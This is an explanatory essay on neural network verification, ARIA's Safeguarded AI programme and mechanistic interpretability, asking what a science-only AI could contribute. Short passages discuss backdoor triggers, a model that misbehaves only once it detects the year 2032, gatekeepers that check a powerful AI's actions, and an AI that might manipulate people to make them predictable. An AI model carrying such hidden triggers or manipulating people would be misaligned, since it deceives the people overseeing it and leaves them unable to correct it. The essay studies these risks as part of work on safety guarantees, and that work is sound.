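Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction in which it lies, the direction in which it is flying, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network then scores five pieces of advice. These are "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on its previous advice and how soon the aircraft will lose vertical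 separation.

A network has 300 hidden units in six layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so tests can never cover every possible input.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties to prove instead. One is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Let ρ be the distance in feet, θ the direction of the other aircraft and ψ its heading (both in radians, relative to this aircraft's heading), and v₁ and v₂ the speeds of this aircraft and the other one in feet per second. The property covers every input with

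- 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800,
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06,
- ψ ≥ 3.10,
- v₁ ≥ 980 and v₂ ≥ 960.

For each of these inputs, the scores s must satisfy

s(clear of conflict) > min{s(weak left), s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right)}.

### Bounds and cases

A much smaller network shows why this is hard to prove. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and outputs y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5.

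The method that takes the least computation, interval bounds, calculates a lowest and highest possible value for each unit in turn. Since x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, each ReLU is between 0 and 1, which puts y between 0 and 2. The specification is true, but these bounds are too loose to prove it because the method treats the two ReLUs as unrelated, when in fact they can't both be positive. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that approximations like this can "make stupid mistakes", but says they work well in practice.

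Splitting into cases gives the exact answer. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The true maximum is therefore 1. But each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs could have about 10⁹⁰ cases.

A third method replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the two bounds gives (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. The inputs cancel, so the total is exactly 1, without any splitting. In larger networks these linear bounds are usually too loose on their own, so the best current tools combine them with splitting.

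Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' algorithm, is designed to split as rarely as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. To check the property above, it searches for a counterexample, an input in the stated set for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables and at first doesn't require them to match the ReLU function. Once it has satisfied the linear equations, it repairs the mismatched ReLUs one by one. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, Reluplex splits the problem in two, with the ReLU's input positive in one branch and negative or zero in the other. It also keeps tightening the bounds on its variables, which often shows that a ReLU has only one possible state. After splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined the states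 of all the others. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks that it applies to, with about 52,000 splits and just under eight hours of computing.

Other properties failed, including the requirement that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. Another counterexample revealed a real mistake, where a network disagreed with the lookup table, and the plan was to retrain the network. Reluplex could not determine whether a counterexample meant that the specification was too strict, as in the first case, or that the network was wrong, as in the second. A science-only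 AI could simulate how often the repeated advice leads to a collision or a needless turn, but people have to decide how many needless turns they will accept to prevent a collision.

### How far verification has come

In 2017 Reluplex took more than four days of computing to check one of the ten properties on 41 networks, and it ran out of time on the other four. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network within 116 seconds each. They produced 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

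The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 specifications for VGGNet16. Each specification requires the network to give a particular image the same label when certain pixels change slightly. Some allow changes to a single pixel, and others to all 150,528 input values.

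Small networks can also be hard to verify. The competition included two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models but are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16. They have two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 robustness specifications for them. The benchmark's designers had removed the easiest cases, so this score understates what the tool can do. They had also removed images with known counterexamples, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would get full marks. One tool did report 200 proofs, but it gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks and finished tenth overall. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose such errors.

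Verification also has a theoretical limit, because Katz and colleagues show that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. A science-only AI couldn't remove this limit, but it might find methods that are fast on the networks people build.

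It might also find ways to train networks that are easier to verify. Such training currently makes networks less accurate. One image classifier in the competition, trained this way, labels 84% of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct under tiny changes to the image for only 66%.

An AI system has already done much of the engineering for one verifier, Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Vibecheck came second in the competition. It settled 3,108 of the main track's 3,373 questions, and α,β-CROWN settled 3,164. The organizers found no incorrect answers from Vibecheck, but they usually notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In the longer term, the organizers want every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check. People could then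 use a verifier written by an AI they didn't trust, just as they can already use Lean to check an untrusted AI's mathematics.

### Language models

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, and there are far too many sequences to check individually. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model on chosen inputs may have to try all of them in the worst case. This limit doesn't apply to verifiers that examine the weights, such as Reluplex, which can cover infinitely many inputs at once. But these verifiers need an input set with a simple mathematical description, and the set of all messages a user might send doesn't have one.

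*BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that works on one prompt at a time. It explores possible responses to bound the probability that the model's response has a given property. Suppose it has found responses with a total probability of 60% that have the property and others with a total of 10% that don't. The remaining 30% hasn't been checked, so the true probability is between 60% and 90%. Exploring more responses narrows the range, and the bounds are valid whenever the user stops.

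BEAVER needs an oracle, which decides whether a response has a given property. A short program can check that a response doesn't contain a certain password, but if the property is harmlessness, the oracle has to be a person or a system with a model of humans.

### Which properties have a formula

The table sorts properties by whether anyone can state them formally. N(x) is the network's output for input x, and A and B are exactly defined sets.

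| Property | Formal statement | What somebody must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | If no input number changes by more than δ, the label stays the same | An example input and δ |
| Input-output rule | If x is in A, then N(x) is in B | A and B |
| Monotonicity | If x ≤ x′, then N(x) ≤ N(x′) | Which inputs should raise the output |
| Equivalence | For every x in A, N₁(x) and N₂(x) differ by at most ε | A, ε and a network worth matching |
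| Absence of a trigger t | For every x in A, adding t doesn't change the label | A and t |
| Honesty | No accepted formula | A definition |
| Harmlessness | No accepted formula | A definition |

Some of the formal properties compare two runs of a network. For example, a network that estimates how many records a database search will return should never give a lower estimate for a wider search. Until 2026 the competition's specification language couldn't describe properties that involve several runs or several networks, but the new version can. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses the word "properties" for what verifiers prove, because "specifications" would suggest a more general language than the field had.

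Comparing two runs also takes more computation. Katz and colleagues could prove robustness around particular inputs of an ACAS Xu network, but could prove it for all inputs at once only on small networks, partly because the general proof requires two copies of the network.

A trigger is a feature of the input that switches on hidden behaviour, such as a yellow sticker that makes a network misread a stop sign. The specification is easy to write if an inspector knows what the trigger looks like, but usually the inspector doesn't. For images, the inspector can still require that no patch of ten pixels changes the label, though this is a much larger set of inputs to check. In a language model, the trigger could be any phrase, date or topic, and the hidden behaviour could be something nobody has defined, such as giving subtly bad advice.

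Parts of honesty can be written as a formula. For example, the requirement that a network always classify numbers correctly as prime or not prime is a rule about its inputs and outputs. But an honest system can be mistaken, so a definition of honesty has to refer to what the network believes. Defining what it means for a network to believe something may not require much knowledge of people, and a science-only AI could help with that. It would be less help with statements that are true but misleading, like the short report about the pump, because whether they mislead depends on the listener.

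Whether an output is harmless depends on what happens outside the network. The same instructions for mixing two chemicals can help one reader clean a drain and another poison somebody.

A developer could avoid defining harm by training a second network, H, to predict which outputs people would call harmful, and then proving that H gives every output of N a low score. One of the competition's benchmarks already has this structure. One network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the specification is that the two distances nearly match. A proof guarantees that the two networks agree, but a person might see no vehicle in the picture. Likewise, a proof about H would rule out harmful outputs only to the extent that H predicts people's judgments accurately, and H is itself a model of humans.

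### Arithmetic on real hardware

Even a correct proof of the right formula may not hold for the program that runs, because verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Suppose a network computes ReLU((x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216) for x between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic the output is x, so a verifier could prove that the output is at least 0.5 whenever x is. But standard 32-bit floating-point numbers have only about seven significant digits, so the computer rounds x + 16,777,216 to 16,777,216 and always outputs 0.

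Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic was too slow. It regularly measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Rounding is also a problem for competition organizers, because whether a borderline counterexample violates a specification can depend on which software runs the network. In 2026 they standardized the software version, which makes the results reproducible, though they may not hold for other software.

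*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing techniques for verifying networks cannot certify that the software is free of faults. It offers 912 test problems written in C, so that tools can reason directly about floating-point rounding. The largest network has 170,000 parameters, about 1/800 as many as VGGNet16. The work is difficult, but the rules for rounding are public and exact, and a science-only AI would need no knowledge of people to do it.

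### The choice of inputs

A proof also covers only the inputs that somebody chose. In the ACAS Xu property above, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they would meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof shows that the network advises a turn, but if the aircraft are at the same altitude, the advice probably comes too late. The property doesn't cover advice at greater distances, which matters more. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with a model of the aircraft's motion, to prove that following the advice avoids collisions. A science-only AI could find this weakness and choose a better set of inputs, because doing so requires only geometry and physics.

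When the inputs are sentences, choosing the set takes knowledge of people. The competition's safeNLP benchmark includes a small network that detects when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small network classifies the list. For each question in their data, the benchmark's designers generated variants with the same meaning, partly with another language model. They then took the smallest box containing the numbers for all the variants and required the network to give the right answer everywhere in the box. Two tools settled all 1,080 specifications for this network and a similar one for medical questions, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662.

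The tools needed only the boxes and the network's weights. But whoever draws a box has to know that "Are you a bot?" and "Is there a real person there?" ask the same thing. Most points in a box don't correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be an input no user could type. And if the designers didn't think of "You're not one of those computer things, are you?", the numbers that represent that question may lie outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

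## Safeguarded AI: writing a formal specification for a world with people in it

The ACAS Xu proofs concern the advice a network gives, but what matters is whether the aircraft collide. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs about an AI system's effects on the world. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI, which began with the same idea. A proof about effects needs a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, which usually include people.

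### Three parts and a certificate

Dalrymple and colleagues build a safety guarantee from three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Where neither is possible, they accept an estimate of the limit, provided it is guaranteed to become accurate with enough computation.

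An electricity grid is an example. The grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Suppose that each second a controller halves any deviation from the normal frequency, while unexpected changes in demand can shift the frequency by up to 0.2 hertz (Hz) either way. If the deviation is now x and the unexpected shift is w, the deviation a second later is x/2 + w. This equation, with the limit on w, is the world model. The specification is that the deviation never exceeds 0.5 Hz.

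A short argument proves this for every possible sequence of demand. If the deviation is at most 0.4 Hz now, it will be at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 Hz a second later, so a grid that starts within 0.4 Hz of normal stays there. The number 0.4 is a certificate, meaning evidence a simple program can check. For a realistic grid, finding a certificate could take an enormous search. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original plan, proposes using powerful AI systems for this search. As with proofs in Lean, a small program would check the results. If a check failed while the system was running, a backup controller with stronger guarantees would take over.

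A world model can handle unknowns by giving each possibility a probability, or by listing the possibilities without probabilities, so that a proof has to cover all of them. The second approach is known as Knightian uncertainty, and the limit on w is an example of it. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for human behaviour, because they doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both accurate and easy to understand.

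"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications by how much safety each kind would provide. Hand-written rules for limited properties are near the middle, and logical formulas that use neural networks to represent human concepts are just above them. A network that represents a concept such as harm is a model of humans. The highest-ranked kind specifies everything people might want in every context.

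### What ARIA planned and what it changed

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to show before it ended that AI could run something valuable, such as grid balancing or a supply chain, better than existing methods and with a quantitative guarantee. He hoped this would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions in this way.

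In autumn 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, worth £18 million, and moved the money to mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he would probably have rejected every applicant, because he expected ordinary AI models to gain most of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the programme had assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that rapid progress had proved this wrong. The revised plan, also called *Safeguarded AI*, which Ammann wrote as the new director in May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

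The results so far are mostly theory and preparation. In August 2026 ARIA listed 22 theory projects, 15 of them still active, which are meant to produce a common language for world models, specifications and certificates. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project, which ran from February 2025 to May 2026, dealt with coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Its team says grid operators are reluctant to use AI for this because it lacks safety guarantees. ARIA has not announced a certified AI controller for a working grid or supply chain.

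The programme runs until the end of 2027. In September 2026 ARIA opened a further call for teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The first decisions are due on 30 November. Ammann cites an earlier project by DARPA, the American defence research agency, whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Software is easier to model than a grid because its code is already a formal object. But a proof about a firewall won't help if somebody tricks an employee into revealing a password.

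ARIA said it made the change because of the speed of AI progress, so the change isn't evidence that guarantees about physical systems are impossible. Ammann still wants to extend the tools to energy and transport as they mature, but the change postpones the test that Dalrymple originally planned.

### A controller for an electricity grid

We can judge how much of such a guarantee a science-only AI could produce by going through the four steps of a research result. The first step is choosing the problem. Dalrymple's criteria for a suitable field include that scientists already understand it, that small errors don't make prediction hopeless, and that AI's unreliability is what holds back its adoption. A science-only AI could assess how well scientists understand the grid and can predict its behavior, but judging whether operators would trust a controller because it came with a certificate requires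 a model of the operators.

The second step is writing the specification. Limits on voltage, frequency and the temperature of power lines follow from what the equipment can withstand. But suppose a storm leaves a town 5 megawatts short for four hours. The controller can cut off either a hospital that has a backup generator or 4,000 homes, including a few with patients who depend on electric breathing equipment. A specification that only minimizes undelivered energy ranks these options equally, since both leave 20 megawatt-hours undelivered. A science-only AI could calculate how long the generator's fuel will last and how fast the houses will cool, but it couldn't determine how much risk to the hospital's patients is acceptable to keep 4,000 households warm.

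Dalrymple planned to fund two to four teams of social scientists to work out how the people affected could agree on specifications and acceptable risks. Ammann keeps this aim and wants specifications to come close to what the public "would endorse on reflection".

A formal definition of harm still requires such choices. Dalrymple's example specification limits the probability that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. For a grid controller, "nothing" could mean that nobody balances the grid. Everyone would then lose power anyway, so the controller could cut off almost anybody without it counting as harm. If "nothing" means that the existing control room stays in charge, the same formula is much stricter. Somebody has to choose between these baselines and decide which injuries count.

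The third step, finding a controller and a certificate, is mostly mathematics, but it depends on how consumers react. With a limit of 0.5 Hz, the controller described earlier can tolerate unexpected shifts of up to 0.25 Hz per second. Suppose each extra gigawatt of demand shifts the frequency by 0.1 Hz, so the controller can handle a jump of 2.5 gigawatts. A million electric cars charging at 7 kilowatts each could add 7 gigawatts if they all started at once when the price fell at midnight. Someone who knew the owners well might be confident that no more than 1 gigawatt would switch on in the same second, and the proof would then work.

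A science-only AI would have to allow for all 7 gigawatts, because it would have only the chargers' maximum draw to work from. It could propose more reserve power, which would be expensive. It could also redesign the chargers to start at random times over ten minutes, which would slow the increase to about 12 megawatts per second. The proof would then depend on how the chargers work instead of on a prediction about their owners, provided the owners didn't disable the delay.

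At the fourth step, somebody judges whether the certified controller does what people wanted. A controller that kept the frequency steady by drawing power from parked cars overnight could meet every limit in the specification and still leave thousands of people unable to drive to work.

| Part | What a science-only AI could write | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the equipment | Equations for lines, generators and batteries | Measurements |
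| Model of consumers | The most their devices could draw | How they react to prices and power cuts |
| Safety limits | Safe ranges for voltage, frequency and temperature | The acceptable risk of leaving them |
| Rules for shortages | The physical effects of each option | Who has priority |
| Definition of harm | A formula | The baseline and which injuries count |
| Certificate and checker | All of it | Nothing |

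For the work in the last row, Dalrymple and colleagues propose something close to a science-only AI. They describe a prover that would learn only from mathematics and computer science, interact only with a proof assistant, and never learn to communicate with people about anything else. They argue that these limits would restrict its potential to seek power. The prover would still need ordinary language models to first index the literature and translate it into formal statements. Hubinger's claim that a STEM AI can't do alignment work is hard to reconcile with this proposal, in which people write the specifications and such a system solves the problems.

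### Whether a world model can be accurate enough

Critics of the approach object that a proof applies only to a model, and nobody has exact models of living things or societies. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the design of a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification could rule out errors in the computer's logic, but not a defective transistor or a failure in the physical landing.

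Biology is much harder to model than a computer. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an easy early target, a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, a machine can check an order against it. Proving that a synthesizer never makes anything harmful would require predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does inside a human body. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares such a demand to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has tens of trillions of cells. But this obstacle is a lack of scientific knowledge, so a science-only AI might be very good at reducing it.

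Two models of society can both be consistent and still predict opposite results from the same policy. Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others, and the government orders a lockdown. If people reduce their contacts by 30%, each infected person infects 2.1 others and the epidemic grows. If they reduce their contacts by 70%, each infects 0.9 and the epidemic shrinks. Virology can't show which model is right. Ammann accepts that in epidemiology, economics and similar fields, the programme may have to verify that a model is consistent, rather than that it is correct.

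Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε in each time step, a controller that always meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1 in 10,000 per hour, this lower bound is 98% over a week but only 42% over a year. But nobody can prove the value of ε for a model of consumers, so the result is still partly an estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a written model to tests alone, but the assumptions could still be false.

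They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan to work and can change it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every way things could go wrong.

Another answer is to stay within narrow fields that scientists already understand, as Dalrymple's criteria require. That makes guarantees more plausible, but a certified grid restrains an uncertified AI elsewhere only by giving it fewer weaknesses to attack. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but says it cannot replace work on AI safety.

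Dalrymple's most ambitious proposal, in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), is to have AI systems of about human ability build the models. They would formalize science, from quantum chemistry to the behaviour of the atmosphere, and how each level of description relates to the one below. A person could then write a specification about clean water, and the model would connect it to concentrations of particular chemicals. Much of this work would suit a science-only AI. Dalrymple would also specify only the absence of a catastrophe and a few limited tasks, which is easier than specifying everything people value, though he expects it to take a lot of effort.

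### Leaving human reactions open

A commenter on that post described a catastrophe that scientific models don't cover, in which AI-generated arguments drive everyone effectively insane. To detect this, the commenter argued, a verifier would need a way to identify arguments that mislead people, which might require a complete account of human values or of good philosophical reasoning.

Dalrymple replied that the powerful AI would only have to argue that its plan meets the specification. People would settle questions of value earlier, while drafting the specification with weaker AI assistants. The world model would also be "largely agnostic about human behavior", so the AI couldn't use it to work out which message would persuade someone. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted the same protection from a system without human models. Dalrymple acknowledged that someone could remove this protection by adding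 a detailed model of how people respond to language.

Dalrymple also wants to penalize plans that make the world differ from how it would have been without powerful AI. By itself, this penalty could give the AI a reason to control people so that they behave as predicted. He expects that reason to disappear if the model leaves human behaviour open, because the best way to limit the largest possible difference would then be to leave people alone. The commenter asked how to define the difference, since anything the AI does will have countless side effects. Another reader offered reasons why propaganda might be unnecessary, but admitted these didn't directly answer the question.

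Allowing for any human reaction works best when the AI acts mainly on machines. The grid controller can be safe whatever the car owners do, because the chargers limit how much power they can draw. But a chatbot affects the world almost entirely through the people who read its replies. If the model allows readers to react to any reply in any way, some of those reactions will be disastrous, so the verifier will have to reject every reply. The verifier could approve even a harmless recipe only if the model ruled out some reactions, and whoever writes that model has to know something about people.

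## Modular addition and finding a maximum: small networks explained exactly

Studying a network that only adds numbers, unlike studying a chatbot, doesn't require predicting how readers will react to its output. Such networks are popular in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights and activations. Researchers train them on synthetic tasks, where a known rule generates every example without human data. The ACAS Xu proofs established facts about networks without explaining how they worked, but researchers now have nearly complete explanations of a few tiny networks. Finding these explanations took mathematics and no knowledge of people. It is much less clear how far they help with large models.

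### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock. So 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. A network could memorize all 12,769 sums, but these networks eventually learned a method that also works for sums that were not in their training data.

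The method places the numbers around a circle, 360/113 ≈ 3.19 degrees apart. For 100 + 50 it works like this:

1. The network looks up the cosine and sine of each number's angle. For 100, at 318.6 degrees, they are 0.75 and −0.66. For 50, at 159.3 degrees, they are −0.94 and 0.35.
2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of the two angles added together. For the cosine, the rule is cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, which gives −0.47. A similar rule gives 0.88 for the sine. These values belong to 117.9 degrees, which is the position of 37. Subtracting 113 takes no extra step, because going all the way round the circle has the same effect.
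3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and 117.9 degrees. The number 37 gets 1, the highest possible score.

With only one circle, 36 and 38 would score 0.998, so a little noise could change the answer. The network therefore uses several circles and adds up the scores. Suppose consecutive numbers are 17 times as far apart on a second circle, so counting from 0 to 112 goes round 17 times. The total for 37 is now 2, and the next-highest total is 1.87, for 30 and 44. The gap between first and second place has grown from 0.0015 to 0.13. Nanda and colleagues' networks used between three and eight circles, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

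Nanda and colleagues found the wave patterns in the weights and activations, then tested their explanation with ablations, which remove chosen parts of a network's computation. If the explanation is right, removing a frequency the network uses should damage its answers, and removing others should do little harm. The ablations confirmed the algorithm. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes the same method in a different kind of network, which processes its inputs one at a time. Changing that network's weights showed that high accuracy depends on these frequencies.

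Knowing the algorithm also helped explain grokking. A network on this task soon gets all its training sums right but fails on new ones, and only much later does its accuracy on new sums jump. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. The network first memorizes the training sums, then gradually builds the rotation method, and finally removes what it memorized. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the memorized answers hides the general method until this last phase, so the jump comes well after the method starts to form.

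This matters for alignment because it shows that a network can develop a new mechanism while its behaviour on tests barely changes. An inspector who reads the weights could notice the mechanism earlier. However, Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished algorithm before they could measure its growth, and an inspector watching for an unknown mechanism wouldn't have that advantage.

### How an explanation shortens a proof

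Human readers may accept an explanation of a network that is plausible but wrong. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) suggest a test that doesn't rely on readers. They use the explanation to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy, then measure how short the proof is and how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the real one.

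The networks are small transformers that output the largest of K numbers. The simplest proof of a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. With four numbers between 0 and 63, that takes about 16.8 million runs, and each additional number multiplies the total by 64.

An invented example shows how knowing a network's mechanism makes it easier to prove that the network is always right. Suppose a network finds the largest of four numbers by giving most of its attention to that number and copying it to the output. Its attention to a number grows by a factor of at least e³ ≈ 20 for each step up in size. In the worst case, the other three numbers are all one below the largest, which still gets 87% of the attention. Suppose also that, per unit of attention, the largest number favours the right answer over any rival by at least 10 points, and the other numbers favour a rival by at most 20.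 The right answer then wins by at least 0.87 × 10 − 0.13 × 20 = 6.1 points. To prove that the network is always right, a program needs to check only a few thousand facts about attention and copying.

If attention grows by a factor of only e ≈ 2.7 per step, the largest number gets 48% of the attention in the same worst case, and the calculation no longer guarantees the right answer. The guarantee still holds when no other number is exactly one below the largest, which is true of 93.9% of inputs. The short proof therefore guarantees only 93.9% accuracy, even if the network never makes a mistake. Running the network on the remaining million or so inputs could improve the guarantee, but would make the proof longer.

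Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and measured how long each proof was and how tight a bound it gave. They checked that the proofs carried over to networks trained from 151 random starting points and with four values of K. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that described the network more faithfully gave tighter bounds.

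Their main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors. A trained network's weights contain many small irregularities that the explanation doesn't cover, and a proof has to allow for their worst possible combined effect. Suppose 100 unexplained terms each change a score by 0.1, some up and some down. If the signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 1, but a proof that doesn't check each sign has to allow for 10. In a network with many layers, these allowances compound until the guarantee is worthless.

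Everything in this test is mathematical, so a science-only AI could look for better explanations and score them itself.

### Reasoned estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to keep the reasoning of a proof but give up its certainty. In the example with 100 leftover terms, ARC would estimate the total as if the signs were unrelated, and revise the estimate if it found a reason why they were related. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate because it comes from the network's structure rather than from sampling (running the network on random inputs and counting the results).

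The intended use is for failures too rare to find by sampling. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests that never make the model think it is 2032 would miss the failure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how knowing a network's structure could help. For example, a program might raise an alarm only if an output meets three conditions, each of which holds once in a million times. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the alarm should go off about once in 10¹⁸ outputs. Estimating this rate by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three conditions' probabilities separately would take about 3 million.

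The alarm, which ARC calls a catastrophe detector, depends on human judgement or a model of it, as BEAVER's oracle for harmlessness does. ARC suggests building the detector from a group of language models that investigate each output. If people supplied the detector, a science-only AI could still work on methods for estimating how often it goes off.

ARC also doesn't intend its explanations for human readers. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, since only an estimation algorithm has to use it. This suits an AI that has no model of what people find clear. But while people could check the algorithm's estimates for common events against samples, they would have to trust it for events that happen once in 10¹⁸ runs, where its estimates matter most.

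ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that, given a suitable explanation of a network, a mechanistic estimate can always be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. This standard is hard to meet even for very small networks.

### From 10 parameters to 432

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the longest time studying the ones that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

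The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller. It gives each position a score and chooses the position with the higher score. ARC showed that the difference between the scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with positive a₀ and a₁ that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. If a₀ and a₁ were equal, the sign of this difference would always be right. In four regions they differ, but only in a way that can't cause a mistake. In the other two they agree to about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only when the two numbers are almost equal. The predicted error rate is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get this close.

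ARC also defines full understanding in a way that doesn't depend on anyone feeling that they understand. The definition counts the bits of surprise in an explanation, where checking a fact that could equally well have been false, such as the sign of a weight, adds one bit. An explanation is complete if its total, plus any surprise left in the result, is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the network. The 10-parameter explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise, which ARC thinks is plausibly low enough. A list of every case in a deep network would fail this test, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth.

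The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC believes it more or less understands this network, and ARC's estimate roughly matches the result from sampling. ARC also used the analysis to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

The third has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. For example, one approximately stores how far the latest number falls below the largest so far. But most of the other 11 have many connections to each other, and the approximation errors grow as the neurons get more complicated. ARC used the idea behind the five neurons to build its own network that is right 99% of the time, but could not turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. ARC would consider an estimate that matched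 sampling "a major research breakthrough".

### Large networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. By late 2025 it had matched sampling on several problems about random mathematical objects, such as the chance that a random direction lies on the correct side of every plane in a random set. It had also made progress on a two-layer network in which only the second layer was trained. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) reports results for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

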